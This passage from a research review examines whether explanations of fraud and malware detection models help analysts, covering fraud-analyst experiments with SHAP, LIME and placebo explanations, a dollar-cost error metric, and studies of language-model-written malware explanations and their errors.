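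Zytek and colleagues also found that features made by people can be confusing. In a child welfare project, social workers used a model with more than 400 hand-made features to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The model was a white-box linear regression and its features had names in ordinary language, but most of the confusion and distrust still came from the features. Some were awkwardly worded, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others made no sense to the users as evidence. One expert could not imagine why missing birth dates for both parents would lower a child's estimated risk.

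These are reports of experience from several projects, not controlled comparisons, but they are a reason not to assume that an expert-built model will be readable to its users. A machine-learning expert may choose features for accuracy, as an automated tool does, and give them names that only another specialist would understand.

### What experts build in practice

The claim by Saad and colleagues is most plausible if the expert builds a small tree or a short list of rules and the tool builds a stacked ensemble. But experts often build ensembles too. Amarasinghe and colleagues studied fraud analysts at a large merchant that used a random forest. Bosch's competition model had 500 trees, and Hur and colleagues trained random forests even on their hand-made features. Freitas writes that most researchers and practitioners use only black-box or ensemble models without trying more interpretable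 ones, although he gives no figures.

If the expert's model and the tool's model each have hundreds of trees, an analyst needs post-hoc explanations for both, and TreeSHAP works equally well on either. Experts can also build stacked ensembles that include neural networks. When the models are of the same type, the main difference is therefore in the features that appear in the explanation.

The size of that difference depends on what the team gives the tool. If the team supplies features its analysts already use, and the tool only selects and tunes a model, explanations will use the same terms as they would for an expert's model. If the tool generates its own features from raw logs, explanations may be full of triple products and wavelet coefficients. Most of the tools Saad and colleagues tested offer limited help with preparing data, so many security teams are probably closer to the first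 situation.

An expert still has more freedom than an AutoML system to favour readability. They can accept a slightly less accurate model, and when nobody understands a feature, they can either reject it or ask an analyst what to call it. The standard AutoML objective rewards none of this, and an expert whose employer judges models only by accuracy also has little reason to do it.

A fairer test would give the same raw fraud records to an experienced team and to an AutoML tool, and have each produce the model it would normally deploy. Analysts who did not know which model was which would then try to explain each model's verdicts, spot its errors and predict how it would treat new cases. To separate the effects of features and model type, the researchers could also run the tool on the experts' features.

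Until someone runs such a test, a team that wants readable explanations can avoid the best-documented part of the problem by supplying its own features and turning off automatic feature generation. This may reduce accuracy. In Hur and colleagues' classroom study, the automated features raised AUROC by about five points, but the gain for fraud or malware detection could be quite different.

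## Experiments with working fraud analysts

Professional fraud analysts know their task well, unlike the students in Tang and Bosch's experiment, who were new to theirs. Explanations could be more useful to analysts, because they can judge the reasons, or less useful, because they already know where to look. Finding out requires an application-grounded evaluation, which measures how well real users do their real task with the explanations. Three analysts took part in two such experiments, both using payments to the large online merchant whose review queue Amarasinghe and colleagues describe.

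### Adding a score, then an explanation

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran the earlier experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?*. Most of them worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had no obvious reason to want explanations to fail. They used the merchant's own model, a random forest variant with 111 features, and 1,300 payments from November 2019 with scores in the uncertain range that analysts normally review. They sampled the payments so that about half were frauds, a far higher share than the analysts would see at work. The analysts could approve or reject each payment but not escalate it.

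The experiment had three stages:

1. The analysts reviewed 200 payments with only the payment details and history.
2. They reviewed another 200 with the model's score added.
3. They reviewed 900 with the score and an explanation, 300 each from TreeSHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter.

Each explanation listed in plain language the six features with the largest contributions. Features that raised the score appeared in red, and those that lowered it appeared in green. The three methods' explanations looked alike so that any difference in the results would come from their content.

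| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good payments blocked | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 36% | 16% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25% | 20% | 44.6 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31% | 12% | 45.7 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 26% | 13% | 43.0 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27% | 10% | 50.3 s |

Jesus and colleagues called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10 percent of the time, a looser threshold than the usual 5 percent. By their threshold, adding the score made the analysts less accurate (p = 0.08) but faster. The analysts were also significantly faster with each kind of explanation than with the details alone, and faster with TreeInterpreter than with the other two methods. But no explanation differed significantly from the score alone in accuracy or time, so the gain in speed seems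 to have come from the score.

The 11-point drop in accuracy after the score appeared is partly due to chance in sampling. The published percentages imply that 92 of the 200 payments in the details-only stage were frauds, compared with 104 of 196 in the score stage. These analysts approved most payments, so a batch with more frauds lowers their accuracy even if they judge just as well. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for this, is 60.1 percent with details only, 52.7 with the score, 59.5 with TreeSHAP, 56.4 with TreeInterpreter and 58.5 with LIME. By this measure, the drop is about seven points, and the analysts did almost as well with TreeSHAP as with the details alone.

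The experiment was also small. Jesus and colleagues chose the sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, but accuracy with explanations was only 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size.

### Agreement and preferences

All three analysts reviewed about an eighth of the payments in each stage, so the researchers could measure their agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.41 with the details only and fell to −0.02 with the score. With explanations, it was 0.53 for LIME, 0.30 for TreeInterpreter and 0.15 for TreeSHAP.

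It would be surprising if showing three analysts the same score reduced their agreement to chance. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the shared set was too small and that kappa was too sensitive because the analysts judged 77 percent of payments legitimate. Three people who approved 77 percent of payments at random would agree on about 65 percent of them. The analysts' agreement fell only from 77 percent to 63 percent when the score appeared, but that was enough to make it slightly worse than chance.

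After each payment shown with an explanation, the analysts rated whether the explanation covered the relevant information, helped them decide faster and was useful. They rated LIME significantly differently from the other two methods on helping them decide faster, and it was their least preferred method overall. TreeInterpreter got the most positive answers on usefulness, though no two methods differed significantly on that question. These preferences did not match accuracy, which was lowest with TreeInterpreter.

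LIME's explanations were repetitive, which may be why the analysts disliked it. It used only 34 of the 111 features in total, and one of those appeared in 89.7 percent of its explanations. TreeSHAP used 89 and TreeInterpreter 107. The methods also often selected different features for the same payment. On average, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about three of their six features, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than two.

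### What a wrong decision costs

Accuracy treats a blocked $20 order and an approved $2,000 fraud as equally bad. For the later experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues devised Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions. Their formula adds up individual payments, but it can be written with totals:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{(\beta + \delta\lambda)\,B + \alpha F}{(1+\lambda)\,G}$$

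$G$ is the total value of the good orders, $B$ the value of the good orders that the analyst blocked, and $F$ the value of the frauds that the analyst approved. The other symbols are weights, which the researchers set from data and after consulting the analysts:

- $\lambda = 3$: a good customer's future business is worth three times the current order.
- $\beta = 0.5$: a blocked customer abandons the order half the time.
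- $\delta = 0.1$: a blocked customer leaves for good one time in ten.
- $\alpha = 3$: an approved fraud costs three times its value, once its longer-term effects are included.

So a good $100 order is worth $400 to the merchant, $100 now and $300 later. Blocking it costs half of the $100 and a tenth of the $300, or $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300.

Suppose an analyst reviews ten good orders and one fraud, each for $100. The analyst blocks one of the good orders and approves the fraud:

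$$\text{PDR} = \frac{80 + 300}{10 \times 400} = 9.5\%$$

The paper gives $\alpha$ as −3, but the minus sign looks like a slip in the text that did not affect the results. It would make sense if $\alpha$ were the fraud's contribution to revenue, but this formula adds up losses. With −3, the example would give −5.5 percent, meaning that the analyst earned the merchant more than a perfect analyst would have. The published results fit a value of 3. With that value, and assuming that frauds and good orders have the same average value, the error rates for the score alone give a PDR of 9.1 percent, close to the reported 8.9.

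These weights also determine when an analyst should block a payment. If $p$ is the probability of fraud, the average loss is $300p$ from approving and $80(1-p)$ from blocking. The two are equal at $p = 0.21$, so an analyst who can't escalate should block any payment more than 21 percent likely to be fraud, even though most payments blocked near that threshold will be good.

### A more realistic repeat

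Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with the same three analysts but showed them payments they had not seen. They kept the real fraud rate of 15 percent, allowed escalation and used 500 payments in each of seven conditions. Two conditions were placebos. In one, the display highlighted random features, and in the other it highlighted details that could not matter, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's network address.

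The mean decision times in the paper include the ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment. The table shows this penalty, calculated from the escalation rates, separately from the time the three analysts themselves spent.

| Information shown | Mean time | Escalation penalty | Analyst's own time | Frauds caught | Good payments blocked | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 79.2 s | 35 s | 44 s | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
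| Details and score | 51.3 s | 13 s | 38 s | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 19 s | 48 s | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 17 s | 49 s | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 57.7 s | 16 s | 42 s | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| With random features | 56.3 s | 7 s | 49 s | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | 62.2 s | 10 s | 53 s | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

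The score saved 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from analysts escalating fewer payments (2.2 percent, down from 5.9 percent), and about 6 came from quicker reviews. Accuracy rose from 76.6 to 82.2 percent (p = 0.03) because the analysts blocked fewer good payments. But they caught no more frauds, and PDR barely changed because an approved fraud costs almost four times as much as a blocked good payment of the same size.

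None of the three explanation methods significantly changed PDR, the error rates or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14. Both slowdowns were significant, even after controlling for the analyst and the payment amount. For TreeSHAP, about 10 of the 16 seconds were the analysts' own time and the rest came from slightly more escalations.

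The share of frauds that analysts caught was about ten percentage points lower with each explanation method than with the score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference may be due to chance. Even so, there was no sign of a benefit that a larger sample might have confirmed.

Accuracy would have been a poor measure here. With 15 percent fraud, a program that approved every order would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, its PDR would be 13.2 percent, worse than the analysts' PDR in any condition.

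### Confidence and placebo explanations

The analysts said they were sure of their decision 12 percent of the time with the details alone and 24 percent with the score. Adding explanations raised this by more than ten further percentage points, and the share of payments for which the analysts felt well informed rose by ten points. The decisions were no better and took longer, but researchers relying on a survey after the experiment would probably have concluded that explanations helped.

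The analysts were less confident with the placebos than with real explanations. They also rated the available information much worse than they had with the details alone, even though they saw the same details plus the score. So they could tell that the highlighted features were useless. Yet their PDR was similar, and they escalated fewer payments than with the real explanations.

The analysts' own time was also similar with random features (about 49 seconds) and with TreeSHAP (about 48 seconds). This suggests that much of the slowdown came from having six more items to read, regardless of their content.

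Placebo explanations had nearly the opposite effect in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), where people solved puzzles with help from a software agent. Some of the agent's explanations taught concrete tactics, while the placebos only sounded relevant. People were equally satisfied with both kinds, but those who had learned the tactics scored significantly higher. They could use the tactics on the next puzzle, whereas an analyst who has already reviewed thousands of payments probably learns little from a list of six payment features. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people, like the fraud analysts, were more confident with meaningful explanations than with meaningless ones.

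### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one. They write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to explanations. But the 2021 paper reports that the improvement over the score alone was not significant, and accuracy with explanations was lower than with the details alone. Its abstract says that all the explainers improved accuracy over the score but doesn't mention significance, which might have caused the confusion.

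Neither experiment found that explanations improved decisions significantly compared with the score alone. Only the later one found that explanations slowed the analysts down significantly. The experiments differed more on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in the repeat.

The fraud rate explains some of the contrast. The next table recalculates the results for 15 percent fraud, using the 2021 error rates and assuming that fraudulent and good orders have the same average value.

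| Information shown (2021) | Accuracy as reported | Accuracy at 15% fraud | PDR at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |

At the real fraud rate, all three explanation methods give higher accuracy than the details alone, because the analysts blocked fewer good payments with them, and good payments are now the large majority. Measured in dollars, the advantage almost disappears. The 2021 ranking, which put the details alone first, therefore depends heavily on the artificial mix of payments and on counting all errors equally. The recalculation is only a rough guide, since analysts who saw fewer frauds might have judged differently.

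The score still comes last in the recalculated results, so something else must have contributed. The resampling may have made the score misleading. If a given score normally means a 15 percent risk, it understates the risk in a batch where half the payments are frauds, and an analyst who trusts it will approve too many. The result could also be due to chance, because the fall in frauds caught, from 33 of 92 to 26 of 104, is too small to support a strong conclusion.

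### Three people, one model

Both experiments used the same three analysts, the only ones available for this merchant. The researchers could randomly assign payments, but not analysts, to conditions. With more analysts, they could have tested whether explanations help beginners more than experienced staff, which would matter to a team just starting to use a detector.

The analysts also always worked with the details first, then the score, then the explanations, so some of the time saved with the score could have come from practice. Within the last stage of the repeat, TreeSHAP came first and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the placebos. If so, some of the slowdown with TreeSHAP could also have faded as they got used to it. The analysts got no feedback on their decisions during the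 experiment, whereas at work they learn from it continually.

Neither experiment tested a model built by AutoML, though the merchant's random forest resembles the tree ensembles that AutoML tools chose most often in Saad and colleagues' benchmark. Jesus and colleagues also translated each feature into plain language for the analysts, which is harder to do for a wavelet coefficient than for "time since last transaction". Explanations of a model with automatically engineered features would probably have helped these analysts even less.

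### What the analysts asked for

Besides wanting more context, the analysts suggested in interviews after the repeat experiment that the software use the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the most relevant information was easy to find. For the $620 payment, where the new address had a high contribution, the software could put the account's address history at the top instead of adding a chart. This might save time, whereas the charts slowed the analysts down, but the experiments did not test such a screen.

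In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested something similar for intrusion alerts. Their assistant uses records of past investigations to learn which groups of features, such as packet counts or header information, are worth consulting for each kind of alert. Real records were scarce, so the researchers trained it on the choices of simulated analysts, which were machine-learning programs.

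Thirteen people then classified alerts by type of attack. Twelve had never used an intrusion detection system, so this was not a test with working analysts. Each person saw four alerts in each of three conditions:

| Features shown | Accuracy | Mean time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 65.4% | 187 s |
| Only those ContextBuddy selected | 86.5% | 142 s |
| ContextBuddy's selection, with the option to see all | 65.4% | 183 s |

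The selected features significantly improved accuracy, from 34 to 45 correct answers out of 52 (p = 0.008), but seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of case, a harmless connection that the underlying classifier mistook for an attack. Seven of the 13 participants got this case right with the selected features, compared with none when all the features were shown.

The gain disappeared when participants could switch back to the full list. This condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed, but participants also said the two views sometimes showed conflicting evidence and they did not know which to believe. Experienced analysts might handle such conflicts better.

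Participants in the ContextBuddy experiment apparently had SHAP explanations in all three conditions, since they rated their trust in them each time. The conditions differed in how many features participants had to look through, so the results aren't evidence that SHAP helps. With the selected features, participants gave much better answers than with the full list, but trusted the explanations slightly less.

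### Other kinds of explanation

The fraud experiments tested only feature attributions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, by Mona Rajhans of Palo Alto Networks, reports much better results for other styles. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. Participants were right 65 percent of the time with a confidence score alone, the closest match to the score in the fraud experiments. Accuracy was 71 percent with a short written rationale, 78 percent with counterfactuals, and 82 percent with a confidence score that users could expand into a rationale. The difference between this last display and the score alone was significant, and participants took less than a second longer per alert with it.

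These explanations might have helped when the fraud analysts' did not for at least two reasons. First, some of them contained facts that bear directly on an alert, such as whether the sender's address was on a list of known threats, while the fraud explanations mostly pointed back to details of the payment. Second, more persuasive explanations might have led people to follow the AI's recommendations more often, which would have raised accuracy if the recommendations were usually right but might have done harm when they were wrong. Rajhans does not report how often they were correct, but did find that novices trusted the written rationales too much. The study had no condition without any AI output, so we can't tell whether people would have done as well with the alert data alone.

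Field studies use real alerts instead of simulated ones but give up control over the comparison. In the SOC described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts chose which tickets to take to the AI assistant, and a few analysts accounted for most of its use, so any time saved could partly reflect which tickets and people were involved. The researchers compared the time taken with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand. They also kept changing the assistant during the study.

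*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes an attempt to make SHAP easier to use in a detector for money mules, people who pass stolen money through their accounts. Analysts found SHAP charts slow to read and needed to know the model's feature definitions to understand them, so the developers had a language model turn the attributions into short summaries. For example, instead of an abbreviated feature name and the value +0.34, an analyst would read that inflows had suddenly risen above the account's long-term baseline. The analysts said the summaries helped them decide sooner whether an alert deserved a closer look.

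Summaries like these could address one of Saad and colleagues' concerns by removing much of the need for a specialist to interpret the charts. But the evidence is the analysts' feedback, not a measurement of their decisions, and the fraud analysts also felt better informed with explanations that did not improve their results.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, measured decisions, but with language models in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, with or without a written summary of the SHAP values. In one task, they estimated the size of the forecast's error. They were right 41.7 percent of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's performance figures, and 39.2 percent when they also had the summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

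The summaries did not improve accuracy in any of the five experiments, but they raised the judges' stated confidence, as did placebo text. The summaries also made the judges worse at noticing forecasts based on abnormal inputs, because they gave plausible reasons for those forecasts too. People may react differently from language models, and forecasting electricity use is very different from detecting fraud. A fraud team could still test for the same problem by including some payments with corrupted data and checking whether its analysts notice them less often when a fluent summary accompanies the score.

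## Demonstrations of explanations for malicious files

Fraud analysts can usually tell what the features in an explanation refer to, such as an address or an amount. Malware analysts want to know what a file does, but the features behind a verdict on a file mostly describe its structure. Much of the evidence on explaining such verdicts comes from demonstrations, in which researchers explain a few verdicts and either judge the explanations themselves or show them to an expert.

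### What a file classifier sees

The evidence collector that Choi (2026), in *MARS*, describes for Windows and Linux programs extracts static features such as headers, sections, imported functions, readable strings and digital signatures. For Android apps, detectors often also use the permissions an app requests. Nearly all of these features have both a suspicious and an innocent explanation:

| Feature | Why malware might have it | Why a harmless file might have it |
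|---|---|---|
| Implausible compilation date in the header | The author forged it | Some build tools write a meaningless date |
| High entropy | The author encrypted the code | The file contains compressed images |
| Imported function that writes to another program's memory | It injects code into a browser | It is a debugger |
| Web address among the strings | It takes orders from a server | It checks for updates |
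| Permission to read text messages | It steals login codes from a bank | It is a messaging app |

Entropy measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of bytes with value $i$. $H$ is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all values are equally common. Compression and encryption raise it towards 8. Malware authors often pack their programs, which means compressing or encrypting the code and adding a small loader that restores it when the program runs. The imports of a packed file may include only what the loader needs, so they reveal little about the code inside.

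Imports are weak evidence of behaviour even in an unpacked file. In instructions to language models, Choi warns that networking functions show a program could communicate, not that it did. An explanation that lists high entropy, few imports and an odd date could fit ransomware and a keylogger equally well.

### A PDF detector and one expert

In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer neural network to detect malicious PDFs from 135 features, such as the number of fonts and the amount of JavaScript. The network was 99.6 percent accurate. They then used eight attribution methods to list the ten most relevant features for a set of malicious PDFs, and showed the lists to a security expert who had over ten years' experience and had used explanation methods once before.

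The table covers four of the methods. Integrated Gradients adds up the changes in the score as the input changes gradually from a reference input to the real file. Occlusion replaces features with reference values and records how the score changes. Faithfulness is the correlation between the credit a method gives to features and the drop in the model's probability when the researchers alter those features. The paper reports faithfulness only as an overall average for each method.

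| Method | Top feature | JavaScript count in top ten? | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Average position of images | No | 0.777 |
| Occlusion | Time zone of creation date | No | 0.676 |
| LIME | JavaScript count | Yes | 0.217 |
| SHAP | Maximum position of images | No | 0.171 |

Bhusal and colleagues write that most of the methods captured key signs of malicious PDFs, and they name two JavaScript counts as examples. But only two of the eight lists, those from LIME and a simple gradient method, include either count.

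The expert immediately said they would use only the methods that ranked the average image position first, such as Integrated Gradients, and discard the others. This is risky because all eight methods were explaining the same network. Someone who keeps the list that best matches their own knowledge of malware will get a plausible explanation even if the network relies on something else. Integrated Gradients also had the highest faithfulness score, but the test may favour it, since the test and the method both move features away from their real values.

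Occlusion, by contrast, scored well on faithfulness, but Bhusal and colleagues considered its explanations poor. The creation dates it listed do seem to be weak evidence of whether a PDF is malicious. But if the network had learned to rely on dates, as AutoGluon's ransomware detector relied on timestamps, a faithful explanation would look much like Occlusion's list, and the fault would lie with the detector.

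SHAP ranked fifth a feature called "author_dot", which counts the dots in the document's author field. The expert found this interesting but had not previously considered it a sign of malware. It could be a new clue, perhaps because some attackers' software fills in the field with a web address. Or it could be an accident of the dataset. If many of the harmless files were academic papers, for instance, the dots could come from the authors' initials, and the network would have learned to recognise papers. SHAP's low faithfulness score suggests that the network may also have hardly used the feature.

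Researchers could separate these possibilities with two tests. Changing the number of dots and rescoring the files would show whether the network uses the feature. Testing the feature on PDFs from other sources would show whether it indicates malware more generally. The expert similarly asked for real examples in which the feature had helped, along with a verbal explanation. Even if the feature does indicate malware, it might not remain useful, since an attacker can type anything into the author field.

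The interview shows that an expert can read these rankings and still not know how to interpret some of the features. One person's reaction can't show how common this is. It also can't show whether the rankings would improve decisions, because the expert interpreted lists and did not judge any files.

### From feature scores to sentences

Language models can supply the verbal explanation that the expert wanted. In a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Ali (May 2026), in *Design and Development of a Human-Centered Explainable Malware Classification System*, built a system with three steps:

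1. A classifier judges a Windows program.
2. SHAP or LIME identifies the features that contributed most.
3. A small language model running on the same computer turns them into a text for an analyst, a manager or an ordinary user, with the help of a list of what each feature can mean.

Ali used a balanced sample of 2,000 files from EMBER-2018, a public malware dataset, and described each with 618 "interpretable" features. The best classifier, XGBoost, made nine errors on 300 test files, an accuracy of 97.0 percent. But many of the features are hard to interpret. EMBER sorts stretches of a file into 16 levels of entropy and counts bytes in 16 ranges of values at each level. So "byte_entropy_242", the second most important feature for the random forest, is the count of bytes with values from 32 to 47 in the stretches with the highest entropy. Judging by the numbering, 512 of the 618 features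 are byte counts.

SHAP ranked the compilation timestamp first for all five supervised models. Ali attributes this to malware authors often forging the timestamp, and takes the agreement between models and methods as a reason for confidence. But all five models learned from the same 1,400 files. If the malicious and harmless files in the sample date from different periods, every model could learn that difference, and SHAP and LIME would both report it correctly. The random split into training and test files would not expose the problem.

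The thesis gives an example of a text the model wrote for analysts about a malicious file. Two of the features it describes record whether the file contains debugging information and relocations (data that lets Windows load the program at a different address). Both have the value 0, which means the file contains neither. But the text cites "the presence of relocations (Has Relocations: 0.00)" and of debugging information as grounds for suspicion, and gives a fluent reason for each. Ali discusses the example approvingly and does not mention that the model reversed both facts.

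Ali's checks could not have caught this error:

- LIME's simple model gave the same verdict as XGBoost on all 200 files tested. This compares only the verdicts, so a score of 0.55 from one and 0.99 from the other would count as agreement.
- The SHAP values added up to the model's score. They do so by design, and this says nothing about the text written afterwards.
- The analyst texts named 51 percent of the top five features on average. A text can name a feature and still be wrong about it.

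The last figure also differed between the two language models, at 72.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and 30 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. Ali recommends Llama as the main model because its texts are shorter and more consistently structured.

No analyst tested the system, because Ali considered a formal user study outside the scope of the thesis. Ali nevertheless concludes, partly from a readability formula, that the findings strongly suggest an improvement in trust and usability. The formula rated the texts for ordinary users as the easiest to read, at about an eighth-grade level. It rated the managers' texts as harder to read than the analysts', although the managers' texts were meant to be less technical.

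*Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) also describes how researchers fine-tuned language models to explain in words the reasoning behind the EMBER classifier's numeric score. They expect the explanations to improve analysts' trust and help them validate verdicts.

### How to check a written explanation

A written explanation can be wrong about the classifier or about the file. For example, it may name a feature that had no effect on the classifier's score, or report relocations that the file doesn't contain. Altering features and rescoring the file can help detect the first kind of error, but detecting the second requires inspecting the file.

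Comparing a text's wording with a reference answer is a poor way to check whether the text is correct. *MaLAware* (2025) ranked language models' descriptions of malware partly by ROUGE, a family of measures of how much a text overlaps with a reference. If the reference is "the program contacts a server" and the model writes "the program never contacts a server", the simplest version of ROUGE gives the model's answer a recall of 100 percent, because it contains all five words of the reference.

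*Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) proposes MalEval, a stricter evaluation framework that breaks both an expert's report and a language model's answer into chains connecting facts in the code to behaviours. By comparing the chains, an evaluator can check whether the model found the right behaviour and had the right evidence for it. This tests whether the explanation is true of the program, but not whether a separate classifier reached its verdict for the same reasons.

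Giving the language model more background knowledge doesn't reliably help. Ali suggests letting it retrieve security documents in future versions. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis*, Ng (2026) tested retrieval with several models that explained reports from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Retrieval often made the explanations worse by adding generic or loosely related material. Ng argues that the report usually contains enough evidence already, and that the main task is to pick out the important parts.

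MARS, Choi's system, changes how the verdict is made so that part of the explanation must be faithful. The language model does not give a verdict. It makes separate claims about a file, puts each in a category and rates its severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula then adds up the claims:

$$S = \sum_{c} w_{\text{type}(c)} \cdot m(\text{severity}(c))$$

The weight $w$ depends on the category, and the multiplier $m$ rises from 0.55 to 1.5 with severity. Suppose the model makes these three claims:

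| Claim | Weight | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports functions often used to inject code | 2.2 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Contains an unfamiliar web address | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Has a trusted signature | −1.5 | 1.0 | −1.50 |

The total is 2.25, so the file is suspicious if that label covers scores from 2 to 4. An analyst who recognises the web address as a harmless update server can remove that claim, which lowers the score to 1.25 and makes the verdict benign. This subtraction works because the decision rule is the sum itself, whereas SHAP values don't allow it when features interact.

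However, the language model still chooses the claims and their severity, and the formula does not ensure that the claims are true. MARS has an optional second pass in which a model judges whether the evidence supports each claim, but Choi notes that this pass's errors may be correlated with those of the first. Experts did not check the claims, and Choi did not measure whether the claims helped analysts.

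The method also reduced accuracy. Choi tested six language models on 1,195 programs and found that asking a model directly for a verdict was 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points more accurate than MARS's claims, using the same model and evidence. A model can also give a written rationale with a direct verdict, but Choi points out that a plausible rationale may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

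### People working with written descriptions

The main experiments with people have tested descriptions of a program's code, which are closer to what malware analysts need than reasons for a classifier's score. In an early example, Fujii and Yamagishi (*Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM*, November 2024) gave GPT-4, as of May 2023, the code of one ransomware program and compared its descriptions with a security company's article that mentioned 11 things the program did. From decompiled code, which software has reconstructed into something like a programming language, GPT-4 covered 9 or 10 of the 11, depending on the prompt. It covered only 1 to 3 from disassembled code, which is a more literal list of processor instructions.

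Six analysts then used the descriptions to answer questions about the program. On a four-point scale, they gave the descriptions average scores of 3.83 for fluency and 3.17 for practicality. All six had the descriptions, so the study can't show whether having them made anyone faster or more accurate.

Fujii and Yamagishi also looked for invented functions and found none. The program had 62 routines of its own, so even if they checked a description of each one and would have noticed every invention, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. One analyst with more than ten years' experience complained that the texts forced links between unrelated details and malware. The researchers had told GPT-4 to focus on suspicious parts, partly because that instruction did well on coverage. A description's coverage score rises when it mentions real malicious behaviour but does not fall when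 it makes innocent code sound malicious.

*REx86* added a comparison group. In *REx86* (2025), cybersecurity students had up to three hours to work out the purpose of a program that planted squirrel-related material on a computer to incriminate its user. Some had comments and a chat assistant from REx86, a language model fine-tuned on this kind of code. Others had the same help from the original model, and a third group had neither. The published percentages fit these counts:

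| Help | Found the purpose |
|---|---|
| REx86 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Original model | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| None | 3 of 9 (33%) |

The differences could easily be due to chance. However, students who used REx86 were significantly more likely than those who used the original model to say that their model helped them understand individual lines. The researchers call the results preliminary because the study included only students and a single program.

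The largest of these experiments is Basque, Doria and colleagues' *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026). The participants were 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled code. Each examined two programs, one with a language model's help and one without. The programs were a server and an encrypted file manager, not malware. Participants had to explain how to obtain a secret stored in each. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the time taken.

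With the model, novices' average scoring rate nearly doubled, to a level not significantly different from the experts'. The experts' rate did not change significantly. However, this measure favours people who stop early. Someone who scores 2 points in 10 minutes has twice the rate of someone who scores 8 points in 80 minutes, but a malware report based on the first person's work would be much less complete.

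Ten explanations written with the model's help contained a misunderstanding, the same number as without it. But only participants who used the model described things that did not exist. In three cases, the model had suggested a nonexistent memory error and the participant included it in the final explanation. These participants also spent far longer than average on that code. *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025) also reports invented details, exaggerations and omissions, some of which take experience and attention to notice. Novices may therefore benefit most from AI-generated explanations but be least able to correct them.

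Basque and colleagues found that experts rated some of the model's features as more useful than their results suggested, so the high ratings in Fujii and Yamagishi's study are weak evidence that the descriptions improved the analysts' work.

The two studies also suggest different times to read a description. The two most experienced analysts in Fujii and Yamagishi's study read the descriptions after their own analysis to check for discrepancies. This order protects a reader from adopting the model's mistakes at the outset. In Basque and colleagues' experiment, nine of the ten people who understood the most per minute with the model's help asked all their questions about a piece of code the first time they looked at it. Asking early may have made them faster, or they may have been skilled enough not to need to ask again.

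## Automated tools designed to be readable, and how they were tested

Researchers usually explain malicious files by adding a second method to a finished detector. Developers of AutoML tools can deal with readability earlier, by changing which models the tool considers or what it optimises. They can also show users more of the search, or tell them what to do when the resulting model is poor.

### Building a model from readable parts

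The most direct way to get a readable model from an automated tool is to let it build little else. Coors, Schalk and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Componentwise Boosting*, describe a tool that writes the score as a sum:

$$f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + f_{\text{deep}}(x)$$

Each $f_j$ is the effect of a single feature, which the tool can plot as a line or curve. Each $f_{ij}$ is the joint effect of two features, which it can plot as a surface. The last term is a set of deep trees that nobody could read. For the online shop, the tool would work like this:

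1. It starts with the same score for every past payment and calculates the errors.
2. It fits a separate line and curve to the errors for each feature, and picks the one that reduces them most.
3. It adds a small fraction of that line or curve to the model, recalculates the errors and repeats.
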